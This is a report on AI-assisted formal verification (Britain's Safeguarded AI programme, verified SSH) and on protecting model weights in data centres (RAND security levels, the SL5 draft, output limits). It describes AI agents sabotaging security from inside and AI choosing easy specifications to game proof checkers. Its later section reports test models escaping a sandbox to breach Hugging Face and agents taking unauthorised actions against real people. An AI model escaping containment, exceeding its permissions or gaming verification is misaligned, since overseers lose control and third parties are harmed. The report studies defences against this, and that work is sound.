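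Maintainers have a stronger reason than habit to object to a Rust conversion, because they could become responsible for every bug in code they didn't write. Dnsmasq, a program that helps devices find addresses on a network and comes with many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory errors in it in 2017. Under the Great Refactor, someone in that position could receive thousands of lines of machine-written code in an unfamiliar language. If the maintainer refused it, the Great Refactor would have to maintain the Rust version itself and copy over each later change to the C code. Once the Great Refactor ended, someone else would have to take over or the Rust version would fall behind.

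Slow updating limits the benefit of both patches and translations. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators are afraid of disrupting a system that works. Adopting a translated library would mean replacing a whole component, a bigger change than a small patch, and Reboot's results on unseen tests suggest that operators' caution would be reasonable.

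## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Most of the faulty Rust translations that Hassnain found had passed their developers' own checks. Safeguarded AI, a British programme, aims to have AI prove its code correct rather than rely on such checks. It began in 2024 with the larger aim of letting AI systems act in the physical world only when someone could prove that the action was safe enough. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the programme, which ends in late 2027.

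Under the original plan, the programme would have built mathematical tools, paid a non-profit £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and tested the results in fields such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials. The tests were also meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which might persuade governments that the most powerful systems should act only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would let an AI's proposal through only if it came with a proof of safety. Ammann contrasts this approach with the usual way of releasing AI, as a general-purpose chat service.

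### A gatekeeper for a power grid

ARIA's David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was also the lead author of the 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI", which describes the world model, specification and verifier that a gatekeeper needs.

An electricity grid must supply as much power as its customers are using at every moment, or parts of it shut down. Suppose an AI plans tomorrow's supply. Two power stations will produce 800 megawatts each, and the AI proposes keeping another 1,000 megawatts in reserve, ready to start at once.

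The world model describes what could go wrong. Each station has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing during the day, and the two fail independently. Demand may exceed the forecast by up to 150 megawatts. The model gives no probabilities for demand, so a proof has to hold for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, because they doubt anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

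The specification is that the chance of a blackout during the day must be no more than one in 100,000.

The verifier then searches for a proof. If one station fails, the grid is short by at most 800 + 150 = 950 megawatts, which the reserve covers. A blackout therefore requires both stations to fail. The chance of that is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan.

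Now suppose the AI proposes a cheaper plan with only 900 megawatts in reserve. A single failure could cause a blackout if demand is at the top of its range. The chance that at least one station fails may be as high as two in 1,000, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan and a conventional controller runs the grid. The real risk might be much smaller, since demand is rarely that high, but the verifier cannot take this into account because the model doesn't include the probability of high demand. With a cautious model, the gatekeeper rejects some safe plans, and customers pay for the extra reserve.

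If the model is right, the true chance is at most one in a million. This upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that the stations fail independently. If one storm could stop both, the bound would rise to one in 1,000, and the gatekeeper would have to reject even the first plan.

Blackouts can also happen whatever the AI does, so in the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. Someone still has to decide what "nothing" means on a grid, where keeping yesterday's schedule could itself cause a blackout.

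Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With half-hour steps, a day has 48. If ε is one in a million, there is up to a 48 in a million chance that the proof does not apply to tomorrow, which is nearly five times the total risk that the specification allows. To stay within the limit, the model would have to be wrong less than once in about five million half-hours, or 300 years, which nobody could confirm by watching a grid. The guarantee can be no better than the evidence for the model, though the real risk may be lower because a wrong model would not always lead to a blackout.

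### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this problem rules out strong guarantees against most of the dangers people worry about. He points out that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out certain faults inside the program but could not show that the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave around 80% of it.

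Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using guarantees to limit the risk from machines that make DNA to order. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Google scientists took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map fills 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

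This criticism is fair for a machine that must never make anything harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That might require little more than checking each order against a list of them, though it would not stop someone from ordering a new pathogen.

Writing the specifications is the other difficulty. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never misinform anyone. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so it is unclear what the specification should forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that a simple substitute can fail once an AI optimises against it. For instance, if the grid's specification measured harm only by the megawatts lost, an AI looking for the cheapest plan might leave a hospital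 exposed because the hospital uses little power.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. Checking every wire is impractical, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

Martinez Suñe, defending the programme, objects to Dickson's claim that its defenders expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, since a specification can itself contain probabilities, as the grid specification does. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but it does not show that the resulting bounds will be low enough to be useful.

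They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the world reliably, so any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would show that good models of the world are possible. This seems too quick, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful one. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

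Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thought the approach could be useful if AI became so good at exploiting human psychology that people could no longer safely talk to it directly. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would write a specification against that. Another called the claims about useful guarantees "risible", while a third thought the plan to make software more secure was salvageable. Software is the easiest case because its world model needs to cover only the program, the machine and whatever an attacker can send, and can leave out human bodies and minds. The programme has since made software security its priority.

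### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand

By November 2025, ARIA had funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full bids for the £18 million. It then stopped the competition shortly before the bids were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of them. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the abilities the winner was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

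The political part of the plan also faced problems. The programme had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it. Ammann says events have since proved this hypothesis wrong. By May 2026, her thesis also described timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely.

ARIA therefore dropped the second round of trials on physical systems but let the existing projects finish. In one of these, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director.

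By stopping when it did, ARIA avoided spending most of the £18 million on work that commercial models were about to overtake. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well, since Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came less than a year later. But the original question remains open. Although the thesis still lists energy as a possible application, ARIA no longer has a funding round for showing that a gatekeeper can run part of a real grid.

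### The toolkit

The money went into an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. The thesis divides this work into theory, infrastructure, ways for people to supervise the AI, and social questions.

The theory teams want a common language for very different kinds of system. A realistic power grid model has to combine equations for the flow of electricity, on-off switches, random breakdowns and perhaps a neural network that controls the batteries. Engineers have good languages for each of these but no standard way to reason about them together. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

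The toolkit would also store certificates, which are compact evidence that a system meets its specification. One kind assigns every state of the grid a score of zero or more, with a score of at least 1 for any blackout. If, from every other state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score, then the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most the starting score.

If the score is frozen as soon as a blackout happens, the average final score is at least the chance of a blackout, because a blackout scores at least 1. The average never rises, so it cannot exceed the starting score. A starting score of 0.00001 therefore proves that the chance of a blackout is at most one in 100,000.

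Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. An AI can find one by any method, including training a neural network to produce it, and a small checker then only has to confirm that the conditions hold. This can still be difficult, because the conditions must hold in every state of the model, and a grid model may have infinitely many. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a team at the University of Birmingham is working on these certificates. Other theory teams are at Oxford, York and Southampton, and together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

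The infrastructure would work like a database that accepts a new statement only if it comes with a proof. Thousands of AI agents could each work on their own copy and merge the results later. A failed merge would identify the rule the change had broken. The supervision tools would show people the assumptions and unusual cases that most need their attention. They would also monitor a running system for signs that its world model was wrong.

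The social strand covers Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to the machine in front of the buyer, how companies could let outsiders check a proof without revealing trade secrets, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The thesis describes these as open problems.

This is a lot to expect from a programme with about a year left. Lean already has users, libraries of proofs and AI models that write it well. The toolkit probably has its best chance in areas that Lean's users have developed less, such as physical systems that change continuously and fail at random.

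### Twenty million pounds for verified software

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build and verify security software. By then AI was finding flaws very quickly. Ammann notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

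Ammann argues that attackers have the advantage only because of the way people write software. An attacker who sends data over a network has to make a program do something its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that the program can do only what they intended, the attacker has no flaw to exploit. Ammann deliberately excludes attacks that rely on deceiving employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software or physical side channels. The remaining attacks account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which Ammann puts at £1 trillion a year or more worldwide.

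That figure is doubtful. It relies on a European Commission estimate of total losses in 2020. According to the call, those losses may have doubled to £10 trillion by 2025, which would be more than a tenth of world economic output. But the case for the programme does not depend on the figure being right, since preventing a 50,000th of £1 trillion in losses would repay the £20 million.

ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams with £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team with £2–3 million. It cannot afford six building teams at the maximum amount, which would cost £21 million excluding the red team. The building teams would typically have two to four people working in eight-week cycles.

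1. For six weeks, each team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team attacks the component and reports every attempt.
3. For one week, the building team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

A team that started on time in September 2026 could complete about seven cycles before the programme ends in November 2027. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is roughly half of a typical grant.

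The short cycles let ARIA choose harder targets as AI improves, so another jump in the technology should not leave its plan outdated. They also leave less time for attacks. The HACMS red team had six weeks to attack each set of vehicles, whereas ARIA's has one week and may have to deal with five teams at once. Watching the components being built will help the attackers, and so will AI. But unless AI has made them several times faster, a component that survives the week will have faced a weaker test than the HACMS vehicles did.

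Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can check exactly what they have proved. They keep ownership of the code, but if they have taken no steps within a year of finishing to get it used, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or make them release the code. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, formerly led HACMS, whose software was slow to gain users. The new rules at least give teams an incentive to seek them.

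The call lists six example targets. One is a verified proof checker, which would help prevent bugs like the one that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Another, close to the original gatekeeper, would make everything an AI system produces, including commands to other programs, pass through a series of checks, with a proof that no route avoids them. The proof would not show that the checks can detect harmful output, which would still require a world model and a definition of harm.

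### What a verified SSH server would guarantee

SSH is the standard way for administrators to log in to a server remotely. Almost every server runs it, so a flaw in the program that answers connections can expose millions of machines. The call proposes verifying the part of this program that handles a connection until the user has logged in.

The attacker in the threat model can send any bytes to the server but has no valid login. The draft specification has four main requirements:

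- The server either handles incoming data as the SSH standard says or rejects it.
- Badly formed data never causes a memory error.
- The server moves from one stage of a login to the next only in ways that the standard allows.
- A session opens only after an authorised user has completed a valid login.

All four must hold however events overlap, including when the operating system interrupts the program partway through a task. A flaw called regreSSHion, disclosed in 2024, shows why. If a visitor took too long to log in, a timer interrupted the server, sometimes while it was rearranging its memory. An attacker who got the timing right could take over the whole machine.

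The proof would resemble the one for the keypad lock. The server has stages such as "connected", "encryption agreed" and "logged in" instead of "closed" and "open". The team has to show that no event takes the server to "logged in" without a valid login. The lock had only two kinds of event, but an interruption can reach the server between almost any two instructions. The team must then show that the actual code follows this design, as the seL4 team did by refinement.

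Other researchers have already verified cryptographic libraries and tools for reading network messages, and the call allows teams to rely on them. But Ammann knows of no system that covers the whole login process with a single machine-checked proof.

Even a complete proof would rest on several assumptions. The operating system's kernel, which is Linux on most servers, has to work correctly, and the cryptography and processor have to be sound. If the proof is about the source code, the compiler also has to translate it faithfully. The list of authorised users has to be right, and an attacker with a stolen key would still get in because the server would accept the login as valid. The smallest version of the target also leaves out what happens after login, when one connection may carry several sessions.

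The draft specification also doesn't define what the server must accept, and the final version needs to. A server that rejected every connection would meet all four requirements, just as a lock that never opens satisfied the first specification of the keypad lock. The team would immediately notice if nobody could log in, but a server that wrongly rejected one unusual but valid kind of message would be harder to spot. Earlier researchers found that even mature SSH programs sometimes break the standard, so a strict server might also refuse older software that administrators still depend on.

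### No winners announced yet

ARIA intended to tell the first applicants its decisions by 31 July 2026 and have work start on 1 September. On that schedule, the first cycle would have ended in late October. On 3 December, ARIA was still due to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", according to Ammann's funding page. ARIA had published no results from a red-team exercise by then.

A second round closed on 31 October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 30 November as the date for notifying applicants and says ARIA may fund none of them. A team that starts in January 2027 would have time for only about five cycles.

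Private investors are also moving into the field. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*, describes Sequent, a London start-up that raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. &Truth is a much larger company whose founders include Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of the 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports that the company raised $70 million in its first funding round, not far short of Safeguarded AI's whole budget.

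This investment weakens the case for ARIA to fund AI tools that prove properties of code. There is a stronger case for funding free components, such as an SSH server, and publishing the record of independent attacks on them.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

Before AI, proofs about software took years of expert work. The proof for the CompCert compiler took six person-years and ran to about 100,000 lines, and the proof for seL4 took longer.

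In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested how well AI models could write a program and its proof together from a specification they were given. Ammann reports that on their benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The rates differ partly because Dafny passes many routine steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof spelled out.

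After the AI-written proofs about zlib and Fermat's Last Theorem, the Lean result looks very dated. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions. Finding and formalising a hard proof no longer requires an expert with years to spare.

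These results do not include a figure for effort per line of verified software to compare with seL4's, but we can estimate how much faster proof work must become for ARIA's plan to succeed. Four people working for six weeks provide about half a person-year. At seL4's original rate of roughly 340 lines per person-year, they would verify about 170 lines. If the seL4 team is right that it could now repeat the job in under ten person-years, four people working at that rate would verify at least 460. Suppose the login part of an SSH server takes 5,000 lines. Finishing it in one six-week cycle would then require work about 10 to 30 times faster than these rates. Given what AI did in mathematics in 2026, that seems achievable for the proofs, especially as a team can spread a large target over several cycles.

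AI is also increasing the amount of code that needs proving. Ammann's thesis mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a biology toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has 16,000 lines of code, nearly twice as many as the seL4 kernel. Unless the effort needed to produce proofs falls faster than the effort needed to write code, the share of software that has been verified will keep shrinking.

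### Why specifications are now harder than proofs

A famous mathematical problem already has an agreed specification. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for centuries before an AI wrote the formal proof. By contrast, the rules for SSH fill dozens of pages of English, and official processor descriptions run to hundreds. Ammann notes that people may notice ambiguities in such documents only when two products that follow them behave differently.

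Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is hard for an AI to cheat. This is true as long as the specification is fixed, but an AI that also writes the specification can choose one that is easy to satisfy. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the keypad lock, one version might require only that wrong codes never open the door, and another might also require that the right code does. An AI comparing them would give the example of a lock that stays shut when someone enters the right code, which only the first version allows. Even an owner who can't read formal logic could see immediately which version to keep. The method fails when both versions omit the same requirement, as they would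 if neither author had thought of an attacker who times the lock's responses.

Experts also cannot settle some questions, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable. A grid's operator, customers and regulator may want different limits, and the programme's social strand includes research on how to combine such preferences fairly. An SSH server involves far fewer such choices, so it is a better place than a power grid to test whether AI-written proofs can keep attackers out.

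## Data centres that can protect model weights

ARIA's plan for verified software leaves out attacks that rely on deceived employees, physical side channels or supplies that have been tampered with. A foreign intelligence service trying to steal an AI company's model weights could use all of these and also bribe a technician. Protecting the weights therefore takes guards, shielded rooms and special chips as well as good software.

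Weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that generating about 750 words with a leading model cost less than half a cent. A thief could also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists four threats: theft of models, theft of the data that AI systems process, tampering or disruption, and AI agents that undermine security from inside. Someone who tampered with a coding model might make it leave a hidden flaw in every program it writes for one customer. An AI agent is an unusual insider because it has valid permissions and works much faster than the people watching it.

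### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once | – |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | 2 |
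| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

Even at level 5, RAND requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. The weights would be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody could enter the room unsupervised. Every query would take the same time to answer, because response times can leak information. Key hardware would need formal verification. Engineers could not plug in a laptop to diagnose a fault, even a serious one that had stopped the system.

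RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted detailed requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from AI companies and former government officials. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

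Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only software that the company has tested and signed. A larger isolated network around the enclaves would hold the researchers' other work. Metal shielding would block radio emissions from the machines, and people would enter through a vestibule that admits one person at a time. Two encryption devices from different suppliers would protect each of the larger network's links between buildings, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

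The task force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, which take years to arrange. The draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to escape or sabotage research, though many of the defences against spies should also help against such models.

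### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the newspaper's main finding to two people familiar with the matter, who put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes both as below level 3.

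These ratings are second-hand and the scale is rough, so the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 probably matters little. Either way, two of the world's leading AI developers could not count on stopping a routine operation by a capable state, let alone a top-priority one.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have recruited from American intelligence agencies to improve their security. Experienced staff can improve monitoring and vetting fairly quickly, but they cannot add security features to chips the companies have already bought.

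### The British programme

In January 2026 Britain's science department, AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre announced a joint research programme on secure AI infrastructure. They began with a call for information, asking companies and researchers for up to five pages on the threats, possible defences and likely customers. The call offered no money. It listed eight research areas, which fall into five groups.

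| Purpose | Research areas |
|---|---|
| Check what a machine is running | Secure boot and attestation; controls on copying weights and on which weights a system may run |
| Protect data during processing | Confidential computing with stronger evidence that it works; advanced cryptography |
| Control what passes between networks | Gateways between systems with different levels of trust |
| Detect intruders | Monitoring of the fast links between chips; records of activity across the whole system |
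| Limit what a model's answers reveal | Defences against people who extract information by questioning the model |

When an engineer switches on a server in an AI cluster after a repair, secure boot runs first. A small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If someone altered one of these programs during the repair, its signature no longer matches and the server won't start.

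The rest of the cluster then checks the server by attestation. The company stores its weights in encrypted form, and a separate computer releases the key only if the signed fingerprints from the server's processors and AI accelerators match an approved list. A server running the wrong software would therefore be unable to decrypt the weights. The British programme aims to extend the check to the weights themselves, which would reveal tampering with the model.

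Confidential computing protects model weights after the decryption key arrives. The accelerator decrypts the weights in its own memory and blocks the host, the ordinary processor that sends it work, from reading that memory. An intruder who fully controls the host sees only encrypted data. Large models are spread across many accelerators, so the links between the chips need encryption too.

Finally, the cluster has to receive customers' questions and return answers. A gateway between the two networks, known as a cross-domain solution, reads each message, rejects anything that does not fit a fixed format, and writes a fresh copy on the other side. For text answers, it might allow only ordinary characters up to a maximum length. This makes it hard to attack the cluster with a malformed message. But a thief inside could disguise the weights as ordinary text, so the gateway also has to limit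 how much data leaves.

Today's chips provide only part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise that their products will resist physical attack. Approved programs can also leak weights in combination, which checking each one separately would not reveal. For example, one program might copy weights into a buffer for a legitimate reason, and another might send the contents of that buffer to a customer. One remedy is to allow only a small set of programs that have been verified not to leak data, alone or together. Formal verification is well suited to this task.

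RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. The British programme therefore has good reason to include it.

The call closed at the end of February. The government said it would use the replies to choose research priorities and plan pilots in a controlled environment. The £18 million hardware security programme that includes lowRISC's new lab covers some of the same topics.

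### Twelve days or three years

Both RAND and the task force want hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Such a limit still works after other defences have failed, because even an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave cannot send data out faster than the hardware allows.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief copying them at one megabyte a second would need about 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second, the copy would take a little over three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

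A thief might shorten the theft by compressing the model. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits would cut the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. The theft would then take three days at the higher limit and about nine and a half months at the lower one. A company would have to base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

The same limit applies to the model's answers. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes of plain text, so ten kilobytes a second allows about 290,000 answers a day. That would be enough for a company with 3,000 employees who each ask 50 questions a day. But a one-megabyte image would take 100 seconds to send, even if nobody else was using the connection.

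A public service would need to send out far more data. If 100 million people each wanted ten answers a day, the answers would total three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model. The connection would have to carry about 35 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over all of it could copy the weights in eight hours. A thief who hid the stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need about a month. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit protects the weights only when they are much larger than everything the model legitimately needs to send out.

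This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The supporters can be right about a model that a company uses internally, and the critics about one that it sells to millions of people.

Limiting outgoing data could also make heavy internal use difficult. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second produces roughly 225 bytes a second, so a limit of ten kilobytes a second would allow only about 44 agents to send out everything they write. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan that weaker models outside can carry out. If only 1% of the text left, the same connection could serve about 4,400 agents.

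Training one model across several sites would be harder still, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data throughout. Under the draft standard, any transfer above the limit between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make such training impossible, and have asked for evidence on whether network links could be made safe enough instead.

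A limit on output also does not stop a rival from learning how to train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

### American plans for level 5

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence work. These sites were meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, a standard close to RAND's security level 5. The plan set priorities for government departments but provided no money for construction.

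Some of the researchers behind RAND's levels go further and call for a national "sprint" to level 5, in an essay for IFP, the think tank that published the Great Refactor. They argue that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers as well as states. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

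One practical reason to involve the state is that private companies cannot give their staff government security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attacker they imagine. The government also has access to stronger encryption equipment and some trusted chip factories that companies can normally use only for government contracts.

Chips may be the most urgent part. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. If nobody pays for them now, a company that decides it needs level 5 in 2028 may find no suitable accelerators on sale. The task force's draft specifies what manufacturers should build, but a published standard does not guarantee buyers, as the makers of A1 systems learned.

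### What public supercomputers require

Governments could create some of this demand when they buy their own computers. Britain's largest recent opportunity is its AI Hardware Plan, announced in June 2026 and worth about £1.1 billion. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) allocates £750 million to a supercomputer that will combine several types of chip for researchers, start-ups and public services. The rest includes £120 million for developing new hardware, £80 million for skills and up to £150 million for an investment fund.

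The supercomputer's budget includes a £150 million advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. The commitment gives a start-up a customer before its chip is finished, which is the help that CHERI's developers needed. It covers chips for running trained AI models, and the government intends to spend another £250 million on specialised chips later.

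The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says the committed money will go to hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware", but mentions no security test. The plan itself says that public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance, and it praises CHERI, but it sets no specific security requirement for the supercomputer. The detailed contracts may contain one. The £18 million for hardware security research is less than 2% of the total.

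This looks like a missed opportunity, since the supercomputer is not due until 2030. The government could have paid chip designers extra for attestation and for memory that the host cannot read. A bonus would probably have been better than a strict requirement, which might have excluded small companies that were already struggling to make a fast chip.

Securing the whole machine to Level 5 would be wasteful, because many researchers will use it for models that they intend to release for anyone to download. A secure section for the few projects that need it would cost less and could also serve as a test site for the joint British programme.

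The American government's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to join the Energy Department's supercomputers and other resources into a platform for AI research. The order requires the platform to follow the applicable rules on classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity, but it sets no target for protecting model weights against a particular kind of attacker.

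### What AI did to hardened networks

RAND defined its security levels when only people could carry out long, complicated attacks. In 2026, AI agents carried out several such attacks, some of them by accident.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only route to a network was an internal service for downloading software packages. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI models breach live systems in cybersecurity tests* (Salivio, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also reached real systems during tests.

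AISI had its own incident the same month, while comparing two simulated networks by testing seven AI models on them in 122 runs. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 19 cases, across ten of the runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so they did not have to get past a barrier as OpenAI's models did. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour.

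An output limit would make that quick response more valuable. At one megabyte a second, a thief could take 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, less than 0.4% of the one-terabyte model, whereas without a limit the thief might take all of it in that time.

AISI's Zero Energy exercise deliberately tested stronger defences than its earlier exercises. It used a simulated company network and, unlike the earlier exercises, had no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

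AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. But a thief who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards and use the model to make the next theft easier.

Zero Energy was a simulated company network, so its defeat is weak evidence about an isolated enclave with shielded walls and a hardware limit on its output. But it suggests that a network with no flaws known to its designers can still be breached quickly. Criminals who obtain similar models may soon be able to do what RAND expected only of states, in which case a data centre built to level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers that level 3 was meant for. The most durable defences should be those that do not depend on finding every flaw first, such as physical isolation, output limits and correct proofs about the few programs allowed to cross the boundary.

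### Lost speed and concentrated power

Security at this level would slow down research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, including limits on how many people can access the weights. Some wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that adopted such rules alone would fall behind rivals that did not, so companies are likely to adopt them late if the choice is voluntary. A national requirement would remove that disadvantage among domestic companies, but not against foreign competitors.

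The task force's proposal to prepare in advance and switch later is a reasonable compromise, but the company may wait too long. Six months is a long time when a new model can be far better at hacking than the last, and moving the weights into an enclave does not recover a copy that somebody has already stolen.

Keeping the weights in a few well-known buildings also creates a risk of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see AI data centres as targets for harming a rival. A state that cannot steal a model might instead try to cut power to the data centre that holds it.

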